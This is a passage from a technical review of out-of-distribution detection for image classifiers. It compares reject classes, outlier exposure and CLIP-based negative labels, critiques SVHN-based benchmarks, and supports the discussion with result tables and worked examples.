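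Guha Roy and Ren report that their method had a lower estimated cost than the single reject class at every share of outliers caught. They describe the costs as simplifications. For example, the matrix assigns the same cost to mistaking a cancer for a harmless mole as to confusing two mild rashes.

The estimated benefit of a cautious classifier also depends heavily on how common the rare conditions are. They make up 44% of the test samples, over twice the 20% in the earlier study. On this test set, a classifier that always abstained would have an average cost of 0.28, while one that never abstained and diagnosed 75% of familiar conditions correctly (an invented figure) would have an average cost of 0.58. If rare conditions made up 20% of cases, both would have an average cost of 0.40.

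### Several reject outputs without labels

Most outlier collections don't come with a diagnosis for each picture. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Learning for Generalizable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, let the network assign its own labels. They first train an ordinary classifier, then continue training with five extra reject classes for CIFAR-10 or ten for CIFAR-100, using unlabelled pictures from Tiny Images. If the network puts an outlier in one of the reject classes, that class becomes its label. If it puts the outlier in a known class, the program picks a reject class at random. For example, a picture of a bridge that the network mistakes for a truck might get the label "reject 3" and keep it in later rounds if the network learns it.

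The warning score is the sum of the reject probabilities, as in the skin study. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Known classes | Unseen images | Maximum softmax | Outlier exposure | Several reject outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.05 | 98.20 | 99.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.83 | 92.93 | 93.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 71.33 | 82.86 | 95.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.33 | 77.53 | 77.70 |

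The CIFAR-10 network ranks a familiar picture as more suspicious than a house number in 0.8% of pairs. The skin classifier with the hierarchical loss makes the corresponding error in 20.6% of pairs, about 25 times as often. The networks and data differ, but the last row suggests that much of the gap comes from the kind of unseen image. When a CIFAR-100 network has to reject CIFAR-10 pictures, using several reject outputs works no better than the skin classifier does, and hardly better than outlier exposure.

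The result for CIFAR-100 and SVHN is unusually good. Thulasidasan and colleagues' single abstention class, also trained on Tiny Images, reached only 85.44%. But Mohseni and colleagues used five times as many outliers as familiar pictures in each training step and gave the outlier loss a weight of five, so the number of reject outputs may not explain the better result.

Their tests of how many reject outputs to use are inconclusive. With 1 to 50 outputs on CIFAR-10, the AUROC had a standard deviation of only 0.31 points. With 1 to 100 on CIFAR-100, it was 5.40 points, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the effect as mild. They conclude that several outputs are better than one but give no separate figure for one. Summing the outputs instead of taking the largest made little difference. The AUROC was 97.83% with the sum and 97.77% with the largest on CIFAR-10, and 88.20% and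 88.31% on CIFAR-100.

The source of the outliers mattered more on CIFAR-10, where replacing Tiny Images with ImageNet pictures lowered the average AUROC from 97.37% to 90.40%. The skin study had an advantage here because its outliers came from the same collection as its familiar images.

### Unseen species

No medical study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test an extra class on diseases absent from training. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) addresses unknown diseases that resemble known ones, but it combines images with text instead of adding a class, on the grounds that methods using images alone often miss such cases. In Shah's test of an extra class on apple leaves, the unseen images most similar to the leaves were of flowers. Shah had removed several uncommon leaf categories from the data, and testing on these might have been more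 like the test on skin.

*Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from moth classifiers. The researchers trained classifiers on the moths of three regions and tested them on species missing from training, found in the same regions or just outside them. The Central American classifier was trained on 636 species and tested on 1,724 unseen local ones. The training outliers were 4,000 or 8,000 other moth species, with 20 pictures of each. The researchers excluded from these outliers any genus that occurred among the unseen species but not the known ones, because a network could have learned to reject the whole genus.

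They compared one extra class for all outlier species with a separate class for each. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the comparison for Central America with a newer network design. The table gives AUROC in per cent on unseen local moths.

| Region and study | No outliers | One extra class | One class per outlier species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern North America, Chen | 86.7 | 85.5 | 83.5 |
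| Western Europe, Chen | 86.0 | 83.9 | 82.6 |
| Central America, Chen | 86.7 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
| Central America with ImageNet pretraining, Chen | 86.0 | 92.1 | 91.2 |
| Central America, Tan | 92.9 | 94.0 | 95.0 |

In Chen and colleagues' tests, a single outlier class consistently did a little better than several, though they trained each of these networks only once. In the two regions with the most training data, both versions did worse than a classifier trained without outliers. In Tan and colleagues' test, several outlier classes did better than one. Dividing the outliers into classes therefore doesn't reliably help by itself.

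These results are compatible with the skin study's because Chen and colleagues use the extra classes differently. Their network has two sets of outputs, one for the known species alone and one that also includes the extra class or classes. The second set influences what the network learns, but the warning score comes from the first. Their training also has no coarse penalty for confusing known species with outliers. Training with a hierarchical loss and using the total outlier probability as the warning score remains untested on these moths.

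The choice of outliers had a clearer effect. In a test that used energy training instead of an extra class, Chen and colleagues replaced the outlier moths with TinyImageNet pictures. The AUROC fell from 90.1% to 85.3% on unseen local moths, but rose from 91.3% to 93.9% on insects and spiders that are not moths. Outliers that resemble the known classes thus improved detection of unseen inputs close to those classes, but somewhat worsened detection of more distant ones. With the total number of pictures fixed, using more outlier species also improved detection of local moths. That favours collections like the one in the skin study, which has many rare conditions and few pictures of each.

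Tan and colleagues go further and give every known species its own "exit" output. If z_c is the logit of species c and e_c that of its exit, the probability of leaving through that exit is

exp(e_c) / (exp(z_c) + exp(e_c))

A training picture of a known species teaches the network to lower its "not this species" output for that species. An outlier raises this output for the few known species it most resembles. The network therefore tests whether a moth is really the species it looks like, rather than whether it is unknown, which suits outliers that closely resemble only one species. Adding these outputs and training on blends of known and outlier features together raised the AUROC on local moths from 94.9% to 95.6%. The full method, which also uses the names of species, genera and families, reached 95.8%.

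A last test used 197 pictures of 133 species from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, 59 of which are probably new to science. The full method had an AUROC of 96.1%, compared with 95.5% for one class per outlier species and 94.3% for a single extra class. But its average precision was only 38.8%. This is roughly the share of flagged pictures that show unseen species, averaged over thresholds. The known species have 18,163 test pictures, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

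## Extra class names in place of extra training images

The extra classes described so far all require training images. A model that compares images with text can do without them, because its developers can build the catch-all class from words, just as they describe the known classes in words.

The standard example is CLIP, a 2021 model made of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. Training on a huge collection of captioned images teaches the networks to produce similar lists for a picture and its caption. To classify a picture, a program puts each class name into a sentence such as "This is a dog" and picks the class whose sentence produces the list most similar to the picture's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. For CLIP, it is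 typically around 0.3 for a picture and matching text, and around 0.1 for a mismatch.

Zero-shot classification is so called because it needs no labelled training images of the classes. But the classifier must still choose from a fixed list of names, even when none fits the image. MCM, a 2022 detector, applies the maximum-softmax baseline to the names of the known classes.

### Words far from the known classes

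*Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes NegLabel, a method that adds thousands of "negative labels", which are words for things outside the known classes. The candidates are nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large database of English words. NegLabel computes each candidate's similarity to every known class name and records the value that only 5% of these similarities exceed. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, this is roughly the similarity to the 50th-closest name. Using the closest name instead would let one odd class decide whether a word stays. NegLabel then keeps the 10,000 words with the lowest values.

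The score is the share of similarity that goes to the known names:

S(x) = Σ_known exp(cos/τ) / (Σ_known exp(cos/τ) + Σ_negative exp(cos/τ))

Here cos is the similarity between the picture and a name, and τ is 0.01. The catch-all probability is 1 − S. As in the skin classifier, it is a sum over many outlier classes, but these classes need no training.

The similarities in this example are invented. The known names are "cat" and "dog", and the other three are negative labels.

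| Picture | Cat | Dog | Numeral | Doorway | Orchid | Known share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House number | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 1.8% |
| Cat | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 99.99% |

Dividing the house number's similarities by 0.01 gives logits of 20, 18, 24, 22 and 15. Their exponentials, relative to the largest, are 0.018, 0.002, 1, 0.135 and 0.0001. The two known names account for about 0.021 of the total of 1.156, or 1.8%. If those were the only names, both pictures would get 88% for cat, as in the earlier cat-and-dog example.

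Dividing by τ matters because the raw similarities are so close together. If τ were 1, the known share would be 39.7% for the house number and 42.3% for the cat.

Adding up the scores for the known names also means that confusing one with another does no harm. One ImageNet picture shows a husky in a shark costume, and CLIP labels it "great white shark". The dog breeds and the shark are all known classes, so the picture still counts as familiar.

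With 10,000 negative labels, a familiar picture can match one by chance. Jiang and colleagues therefore divide the words into 100 groups, compute the score for each group and average the results, so that a chance match affects the score for only one group. The score also depends on the size of the groups. A picture equally similar to every name would have a known share of 1,000/11,000, or 9%, with all the words together, but 1,000/1,100, or 91%, with each group of 100 words. The score can therefore be used to rank pictures, but not as the probability that a picture is familiar.

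### How many words are enough

Jiang and colleagues use a simple model to explain why more negative labels should help. The model treats each label as a yes-or-no test, which an unseen picture is slightly more likely to match than a familiar one. If the probabilities are 2% and 1%, then with 100 labels the unseen picture has 2 matches on average and the familiar one has 1, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.0, so the counts overlap heavily. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 200 and 100 and the standard deviations are about 14 and 10, so the counts hardly overlap.

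The model assumes the words are independent and equally useful. In practice, added words increasingly repeat the meaning of earlier ones or come closer to the known names. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent for ImageNet-1k on four unseen sets.

| Number of words | Farthest words | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.2 | 90.3 |
| 1,000 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| 10,000 | 94.2 | 92.0 |
| 50,000 | 92.7 | 92.2 |

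The 100 farthest words are almost useless because they are far from unseen pictures too. Choosing words by distance helps only with several thousand of them, and even then it beats choosing random words by about two points.

The source of the words can matter more. In *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) replaced WordNet with a list of common English words. With a threshold that keeps 95% of familiar pictures, NegLabel missed 65.4% of the plant photographs in iNaturalist, compared with 1.9% when it used WordNet, probably because everyday vocabulary includes few names of wild plants. The results barely changed on the two collections of scenes.

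The template also affects AUROC, which was 94.2% with "The nice dog" and 91.3% with "A photo of a dog". Jiang and colleagues compared the templates on the same four unseen sets as in their main result, so some of this gain may not carry over to other images.

### Training a model to match "no"

Using 10,000 words is more complicated than using a single label such as "none of the above", but CLIP encodes each label separately, so that label could not refer to the others. The captions CLIP learns from also rarely describe what a picture lacks.

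Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, tested negative labels such as "a photo without a dog", which are related to "none of the above". They compared CIFAR-10 dog pictures with ordinary texts about dogs and cats and with "no" versions of both. The pictures should have matched "dog" and "no cat" better than "cat" and "no dog". With the original CLIP, the four sets of similarities overlapped so much that they were of little use. This makes "none of the above" look unpromising too, although the comparison did not test that label itself.

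CLIPN adds a second text network to CLIP. This network starts as a copy of CLIP's own text network and learns from about three million captioned images, with a "no" version of each caption. One part of the loss trains the network to match a picture with the "no" versions of other pictures' captions but not with the "no" version of its own. The other part pushes each caption away from its "no" version. The image network and the original text network stay unchanged.

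At test time, CLIPN has an ordinary probability p_j for each known class and a separate probability n_j that "no" fits better for that class. It combines them into a catch-all probability:

p_catch-all = 1 − Σ_j (1 − n_j) · p_j

Suppose CLIPN gives a picture of a house number class probabilities of 88% for cat and 12% for dog, with "no" probabilities of 0.90 for cat and 0.95 for dog. The catch-all probability is then 1 − (0.10 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.12), or 90.6%. For a picture of a real cat with the same class probabilities but "no" probabilities of 0.05 and 0.80, it is 14.0%. CLIPN flags a picture if the catch-all probability exceeds every class probability p_j, so it flags the house number and accepts the cat. Each known class has its own "no" probability, much like the exit outputs in Tan and colleagues' moth classifier.

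The wording of the "no" texts mattered less than the training. The trained network's average AUROC on ImageNet-1k was 91.5% with handwritten phrases and 93.1% with phrases it had learned.

### Results on ImageNet

The table shows the percentage of unseen pictures that each detector missed when the threshold kept 95% of ImageNet-1k pictures. All four detectors use CLIP models of the same size.

| Detector | iNaturalist (plants) | SUN (scenes) | Places (scenes) | Textures | Average |
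|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, known names only | 32.20 | 38.80 | 46.20 | 58.50 | 43.93 |
| CLIPN | 23.94 | 26.17 | 33.45 | 40.83 | 31.10 |
| NegLabel | 1.91 | 20.53 | 35.59 | 43.56 | 25.40 |
| Debiased negative labels | 1.78 | 16.90 | 32.13 | 38.67 | 22.37 |

On the same benchmark, Huang and Li's network with eight "others" outputs missed 40.0%, although it had trained on ImageNet pictures. NegLabel's lead over CLIPN comes mostly from the plant pictures, and CLIPN does slightly better on Places and Textures. Some of the pictures counted as misses were classified correctly, since many Places pictures show an ImageNet class.

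The last row is the method of Peng and colleagues. They argue that distance is an unreliable guide to meaning, so some of the chosen words will describe known classes after all. Instead of removing these words one by one, they estimate their total effect and subtract it. If a share a of the dictionary describes known classes, the average match with the true negatives is

(average over the dictionary − a · average over known-class words) / (1 − a)

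If half the dictionary describes known classes, and the exponentiated similarities for a picture average 10 over the whole dictionary and 16 over the known-class words, then the remaining words, the true negatives, average (10 − 0.5 × 16)/0.5, or 4. The program has no labels showing which words describe known classes, so it approximates those words by adding a little random noise to the encoded class names. The share of known-class words, a, is a setting that Peng and colleagues fix at 0.5.

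Text labels also still work well when the image style changes, unlike Hebbalaguppe and colleagues' detector. Jiang and colleagues used black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes as the familiar pictures and set the threshold to keep 95% of them. NegLabel missed 27.4% of unseen pictures, only two points more than with photographs, while MCM's miss rate rose from 43.9% to 70.1%.

Later detectors have improved further on far images. For ImageNet-1k, the far group in the *OpenOOD* benchmark is iNaturalist, Textures and the varied OpenImage-O set, according to *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026). The near group is SSB-hard and NINCO, whose classes are closer to ImageNet's. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares several detectors on both groups.

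| Detector | Near, missed | Far, missed | Near, AUROC | Far, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 79.02 | 68.54 | 60.11 | 84.77 |
| NegLabel | 69.45 | 23.73 | 75.18 | 94.85 |
| AdaNeg | 67.51 | 17.31 | 76.70 | 96.43 |
| CoEvo | 64.64 | 15.24 | 75.37 | 96.50 |
| LAPT | 58.94 | 24.86 | 82.63 | 94.26 |

AdaNeg adapts during testing, using incoming images that probably belong to unseen classes. CoEvo, the paper's own method, starts with NegLabel's words and then updates its points of comparison. Both considerably reduce misses on far images but hardly help with near ones. LAPT, which trains the text prompts, does best on near images but misses slightly more far images than NegLabel.

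SCALE, a detector for ordinary image classifiers, had AUROCs of 81.36% on the near group and 96.53% on the far group. Its classifier also labelled 76% of familiar pictures correctly, compared with about 67% for the CLIP detectors. So negative words offer no clear advantage on this benchmark for someone who already has labelled training pictures.

### Negative words that fit familiar pictures

A negative label causes errors when it describes an image from a known class better than the class's own name does. In *NegRefine*, Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025) found several kinds of such errors in CSP, which extends NegLabel by adding phrases such as "pinnate-leaved item".

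In one case, the known class is "daisy" and the negative labels include "african daisy". CLIP tends to give the more specific name a higher similarity score. For one picture of a daisy, the scores were 0.319 for "daisy", 0.342 for "african daisy" and 0.348 for "blue-eyed african daisy". "Pinwheel", the next-best known name, scored 0.262. If these four were the only names, the known share would be 3.4%, and the detector would reject an ordinary daisy.

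Place names cause a similar problem. A picture of a beach outside Costa Rica had a similarity of 0.275 to "beach" but 0.315 to "costa rica". Ansari and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training data link the country with beaches.

A language model checked every negative label and removed 1,749 proper nouns and 307 words for subcategories of known classes, together about a quarter of the list.

Filtering does not help when a known class and a negative label both correctly describe the picture. A picture of a bee on a flower had a similarity of 0.302 to "bee" and 0.319 to the negative label "tickseed sunflower". For such cases, Ansari and colleagues also try the combined text "bee and tickseed sunflower", which raised the similarity to 0.344. A large rise suggests that the known object is in the picture. The combined text can also raise the similarity for a picture of an unseen class, though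 in their example the rise was only about 0.016.

On four test sets chosen to contain few ImageNet objects, the two changes reduced the average share of missed pictures from 34.5% to 30.1%. On NINCO, the hardest set, the share fell from 68.7% to 62.0%. Removing bad words helps, but most of the near images are still missed.

### Unseen classes close to known ones

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) shows how much of this weakness comes from the choice of negative labels. The benchmark consists of images from ImageNet's validation set whose correct labels fall outside the 1,000 classes, though many are close to a known class. Its tests apply NegLabel's score to several CLIP-like models and vary only the negative labels.

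| Negative labels | Unseen pictures missed, average over models |
|---|---|
| Distant words from WordNet | 74.6% |
| Close relatives of each known class, written by GPT | 58.6% |
| The true names of the unseen classes | 13.8% |

NegLabel excludes words close to the known classes, but these words are needed to flag unseen images that resemble those classes. If "bucket" is excluded because it is too similar to the known class "basket", a picture of a bucket will probably match "basket" best. Asking a language model for closely related words brings some of them back. The benefit ranged from 6.8 points for the CLIP model used in most of the tests above to 22.2 points for a much larger one.

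Nobody would have the true names in practice, so the last row is a limit on what a detector could achieve. It shows that the models can distinguish most of these pictures from the known classes when given the right words. Jiang and colleagues found a smaller gap on the four far sets, where adding the true names reduced the misses from 25.4% to 14.7%.

A larger model can also compensate for a lack of extra class names. *ClusterMine* (2025) reports an AUROC of 83.98% on NINCO for a large CLIP model that scores each image only by its highest similarity to a known class name. The much smaller model in *NegRefine* reached 81.92% with filtered negative labels. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which changes how the negative labels are chosen, reached 84.16% but still missed 60.9% of the NINCO images.

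Text-based detectors look better on the CIFAR sets, where training on outlier images worked poorly. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, Bitterwolf and colleagues' catch-all class missed 84.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures even with the better of its two scores. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* reports a miss rate of 60.1%, and CLIPN missed 48.0%. The text-based models are much larger and were trained on far more pictures, so the extra class names don't account for the whole difference.

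Specialised lists of classes show the same divide between near and far inputs. With 200 bird species as the known classes, NegLabel missed only 0.13% of plants, scenes and textures. Rejecting a bird of another species is much harder. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a single description of the whole picture loses small differences, such as the texture that separates a bucket from a basket. They also show with a toy example that invented outlier names can land among the known classes and mislead the detector. Their method has a language model name the parts of each known class, then checks each part and how the parts fit together. They report that it lowered the share of missed pictures by about 55% on a bird benchmark.

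Wang and colleagues say it is uncertain whether CLIPN would work on medical and satellite images. A list of disease names would be easy to write, but the score is useful only if CLIP has learned to connect those names with what the diseases look like.

### What "unseen" means after large-scale pretraining

House numbers are unseen inputs for a network trained only on CIFAR-10, because they are not on its list of classes and it has never trained on pictures of them. CLIP may have trained on pictures of things that are not on its list. Wang and colleagues used versions trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images that almost certainly includes house numbers and pickup trucks.

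Earlier exposure to pictures of the held-out classes probably makes the task easier. When Wang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10's classes into known and held-out ones, CLIPN had an AUROC of 90.1%. In a similar test, Neal and colleagues' counterfactual images gave 69.9% with a network that had not trained on pictures of the held-out classes. The models also differ in size and design, so exposure may explain only part of the gap.

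Jiang and colleagues consider it fair that the training images may include the unseen classes and that the negative labels may include their names. They compare this to ordinary zero-shot tests, where a model may also have trained on relevant data. They add that developers who expect certain unseen classes can include those names in the negative labels. This is reasonable if the aim is to reject anything outside the classifier's target classes, as a system that sorts photographs of pets should reject a picture of a house number. "Unseen" then means "not a target class", which is still a clear definition.

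Using extra class names is less reasonable if the aim is to detect things that are also new to the model. The Panamanian moths that are probably new to science have no names of their own in any dictionary, and a classifier of known moths could not use "moth" as a negative label. High scores on plants and street scenes are weak evidence that the method would detect such moths. Testing this would require pictures of things missing from the pretraining data, which are hard to find when nobody outside the developer knows what those data contain.

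## What a test on SVHN can show

Many experiments on catch-all classes use house numbers from SVHN as unseen data, and SVHN was the only unseen set in Kim and colleagues' plot of the auxiliary class. A detector that fails on house numbers has an obvious weakness. Abbasi and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, for example, rejected only 16.25% of them. Success is harder to interpret because house numbers differ from photographs of objects in several ways at once.

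### Digits, framing, colour and texture

A CIFAR-10 picture usually shows a whole animal or vehicle and its surroundings, while an SVHN picture is a tight crop around one digit, often with parts of neighbouring digits at the sides. Many SVHN pictures have only a few colours, a flat wall or plate behind the digit, and the blur of an enlarged street photograph.

Semantic shift means that new classes appear, and covariate shift means that images of the known classes look different. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that never learned bicycles, while a familiar street at night is a covariate shift. SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in both content and appearance, and *COOkeD* (2025) notes that this combination makes unseen images easier to detect.

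A detector can therefore flag house numbers without recognising that the object is unknown. One that flags any picture with few colours and little fine detail would catch many house numbers, but it would accept the pickup trucks of CIFAR-100 and might flag an airplane against a clear sky. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) concludes that existing detectors rely too heavily on covariate shift, which works well as long as all the unseen images are far from the training data.

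Crude statistics can be enough to detect unseen pictures in the shrunken test sets that Zhang and colleagues left out of their benchmark. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) modelled only the pixel values of CIFAR-10, using a mixture of three Gaussians. This model detected shrunken TinyImageNet pictures with an average precision of 99.03%. When the unseen pictures came from a held-out CIFAR-10 class, its average precision was 11.17%, about what guessing would give if one picture in ten is unseen.

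SVHN does not seem quite that easy. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Neural Rendering Generative Models* (2019), a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned largely overlapping likelihoods to house numbers and CIFAR-10 pictures. The likelihood mostly tracked brightness and contrast, which did not separate these two sets. A network that rejects 98% of house numbers must therefore use more than this likelihood, but it may still be using texture or framing instead of what the object is.

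### SVHN's own two parts

SVHN's official training and test sets also do not follow the same distribution, as Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) found in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*. They measured the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the features that a pretrained network extracts from two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more similar.

Xiao and colleagues drew random subsets of 10,000 images and repeated the comparison five times. The distance between two subsets of the SVHN training set averaged 3.3, but the distance between a training subset and a test subset averaged 16.7. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2. When they mixed SVHN's training and test sets and split them again, both distances were 3.3. They suspect that the original test set covers only some of the variety in the training set and contains more of the simpler images.

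The mismatch matters most for models that estimate how likely a picture is. Such models normally give slightly lower likelihoods to test pictures than to training pictures. On SVHN, a diffusion model and one other generative model gave the test pictures higher likelihoods, which makes a model look better than it is. A detector that treats SVHN as the known set and scores pictures by likelihood could also look better than it is. If developers set its threshold on training pictures, it would raise too few false alarms on the test pictures.

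The mismatch barely changed the results of digit classifiers. It also does not invalidate tests that use SVHN as unseen data for a CIFAR-10 classifier, because both parts of SVHN show only house numbers. But papers that use different parts may report somewhat different miss rates, so each paper should name the part it used.

### The wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, and in the extended version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that even a well-chosen test set can't repair a detector that measures the wrong thing. Most detectors take a classifier trained only on familiar images and measure either how uncertain its label is or how far the picture's features lie from those of the training images. In their view, neither quantity indicates whether a picture comes from another distribution.

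In one experiment, researchers trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks does not require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the two animals overlapped almost completely in feature space. A distance-based detector had an AUROC of 53.7%. In a second experiment, a small network trained on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks.

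Uncertainty can also be high for images of known classes. Many ImageNet images contain objects from several known classes, so a good classifier should be uncertain about the label. When all the known-class images in a test were of this kind, detectors based on uncertainty separated them from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unseen images to find out how much of the error better scoring could remove. This classifier had information that no real detector has, so its remaining errors estimate what can't be fixed without changing the features. A distance-based detector also improved by more than ten points on average when the researchers kept only the most useful combinations of features. But the best combinations for one unseen set made detection worse on others, so developers can't choose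 them without knowing what kind of unseen images the detector will get.

The criticism also applies to training on outliers. A network trained with outlier exposure still has only the known classes as outputs, and the features that separate them from one set of outliers may not separate them from another. To test an extra class, Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers. It flagged bottles and cans as unseen because they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that an extra class works only when the training outliers closely resemble the unseen images the network encounters in use.

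### The best reply

Much of this argument concerns classifiers trained only on familiar images. A classifier with a catch-all class is also trained to tell familiar images from outliers, at least the outliers in its training set. Li and colleagues call this approach "the most natural way" to resolve the problem, but they object that real outliers, such as those in autonomous driving, are too varied to represent in advance.

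Their experiment is a weak test of that objection. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class, so the extra class had at most 1,000 outliers, from only two classes. Training on a broader collection of outliers can teach a network to reject very different images. For example, Abbasi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained with CIFAR-100 outliers, rejected most house numbers.

A detector can also be useful even if it doesn't measure exactly the right quantity. In Li and colleagues' results, the maximum-softmax baseline missed 83.2% of a difficult set of unseen ImageNet classes with a small network and 56.2% with a very large pretrained one. Using the highest logit instead reduced the large network's miss rate to 44.8%. These rates are still poor, but they show that measurements of the wrong quantity become more informative as the features improve.

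Some apparent failures also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose "unseen" set contained a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

The reply is much weaker for near images. Bitterwolf and colleagues used millions of varied photographs as outliers, yet their catch-all probability missed 72% of CIFAR-100 pictures. Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) note in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* that a background class can help if developers find suitable images, but that with 1,000 or more known classes it is very hard to find images that contain none of them.

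### No detector wins everywhere

A good result on SVHN may also depend on the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 detection scores on two main network designs. They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, from scratch in three different ways, and fine-tuned a vision transformer from pretrained weights. They trained each combination five times and looked for groups of scores that were statistically tied for first place.

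With VGG-13, scores based on logits, such as energy, did best on near images, while scores based on feature geometry became more competitive on more distant ones. With the transformer, most of the leading scores measured how badly a compressed model of the familiar features reconstructs a new picture's features. Simple probability scores were best at spotting misclassified familiar pictures with both designs. A detector chosen by its result on SVHN could therefore be poor at flagging pickup trucks or misclassified familiar pictures.

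The test sets were grouped by distances measured with CLIP, both between images and between images and class names. SVHN fell in the middle group for the CIFAR classifiers and in the far group for TinyImageNet, so its distance also depends on the known classes.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier argue that developers can predict which scores will suit a network from how tightly it clusters its training images. They learned the rule on VGG-13 and applied it to ResNet-18, where it picked about eight of the 22 scores. The average gap between the best score on this shortlist and the best possible result was 36% to 65% smaller than for a random shortlist of the same size. For transformers, a random shortlist did about as well.

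*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained differently, and no detector was best for all of them. The category of unseen image accounted for about 34% of the variation in AUROC, so the choice of test sets can make a detector look much better or worse. Both studies compared scores and did not include a catch-all class trained on outliers.

### Flagged but correctly classified

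A user may care more about whether a picture's label is wrong than whether the picture is unfamiliar. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) separates these aims. In new-class detection, every picture of a known class counts as familiar, however it looks, but in failure detection a restyled picture counts as familiar only if the classifier labels it correctly.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested the connection on radar images of ten kinds of vehicle. They trained 50 networks, which differed only in their starting weights, on simulated images with heavy random noise. Their detector flags an image if its features lie unusually far from those of the nearest reference image, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of images like those in training. The table gives the range over four networks they chose for closer study.

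| Images | Flagged | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.3–1.6% | 93.7–96.1% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48.3–92.0% | 91.0–99.1% |
| Real, from similar angles | 15.8–32.1% | 69.0–87.2% |
| Real, from a higher angle | 81.6–95.6% | 26.3–80.7% |

The detector flagged far more of the clean simulated images than of the real ones from similar angles, although the networks classified the clean ones more accurately. One network correctly classified 91.7% of the clean images that the detector flagged, compared with 83.2% of the rest.

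The flags were of some use. On real images from similar angles, all four networks were less accurate on flagged images, and across all 50 networks, those with fewer flags tended to be somewhat more accurate. Rainey and colleagues found no significant correlation between flags and accuracy for the other three sets. The detector also flagged every photograph of everyday objects and every image of pure noise. If they had tested it on only those two sets, it would have scored perfectly, and they would have missed its many flags on images that the networks could classify.

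This detector measures distance and has no extra class, so its figures do not apply directly to detectors that have one. But a catch-all class can have the same problem. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues' detector, which uses one, flagged most of the dogs in a collection of images in mixed styles.

### A cat from another dataset

Many tests count every picture from another dataset as unseen. If TinyImageNet is the unseen set for a CIFAR-10 classifier, a detector gets credit for rejecting a TinyImageNet cat, even though cat is a CIFAR-10 class. Semantically coherent tests instead sort pictures by what they show, so the cat counts as familiar and only pictures of classes outside CIFAR-10 count as unseen.

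The same confusion affects training. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that outliers from the web often include known classes. A network trained to reject all of these outliers learns differences in style between datasets, and then does badly on unseen images from a new source. In the semantically coherent setting, the network is instead trained on labelled images of known classes and an unlabelled mixture of known and unknown classes.

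The program sorts the mixture by energy, using two thresholds taken from the labelled pictures. It gives the clearly familiar pictures their predicted labels, uses the clearly unfamiliar ones as outliers, and leaves out the rest. A picture of a cat from TinyImageNet can therefore help the network learn what cats look like instead of teaching it to reject them.

No SVHN house number belongs to a CIFAR-10 class, so sorting the images by content does not make SVHN a harder test for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Developers can make the test more informative by adding images of familiar classes with a changed appearance, such as blurred CIFAR-10 cats. If a detector flags the blurred cats almost as often as house numbers, it is probably responding to image quality.

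### When unseen inputs are rare

The scenario below is hypothetical. It assumes that 1% of 10,000 inputs are unseen and that the threshold flags 5% of the familiar ones. Its two miss rates come from Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, with inputs scored by the network's catch-all probability.

| Unseen inputs | Missed | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
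| House numbers | 2.36% | 98 | 495 | 16% |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 72% | 28 | 495 | 5% |

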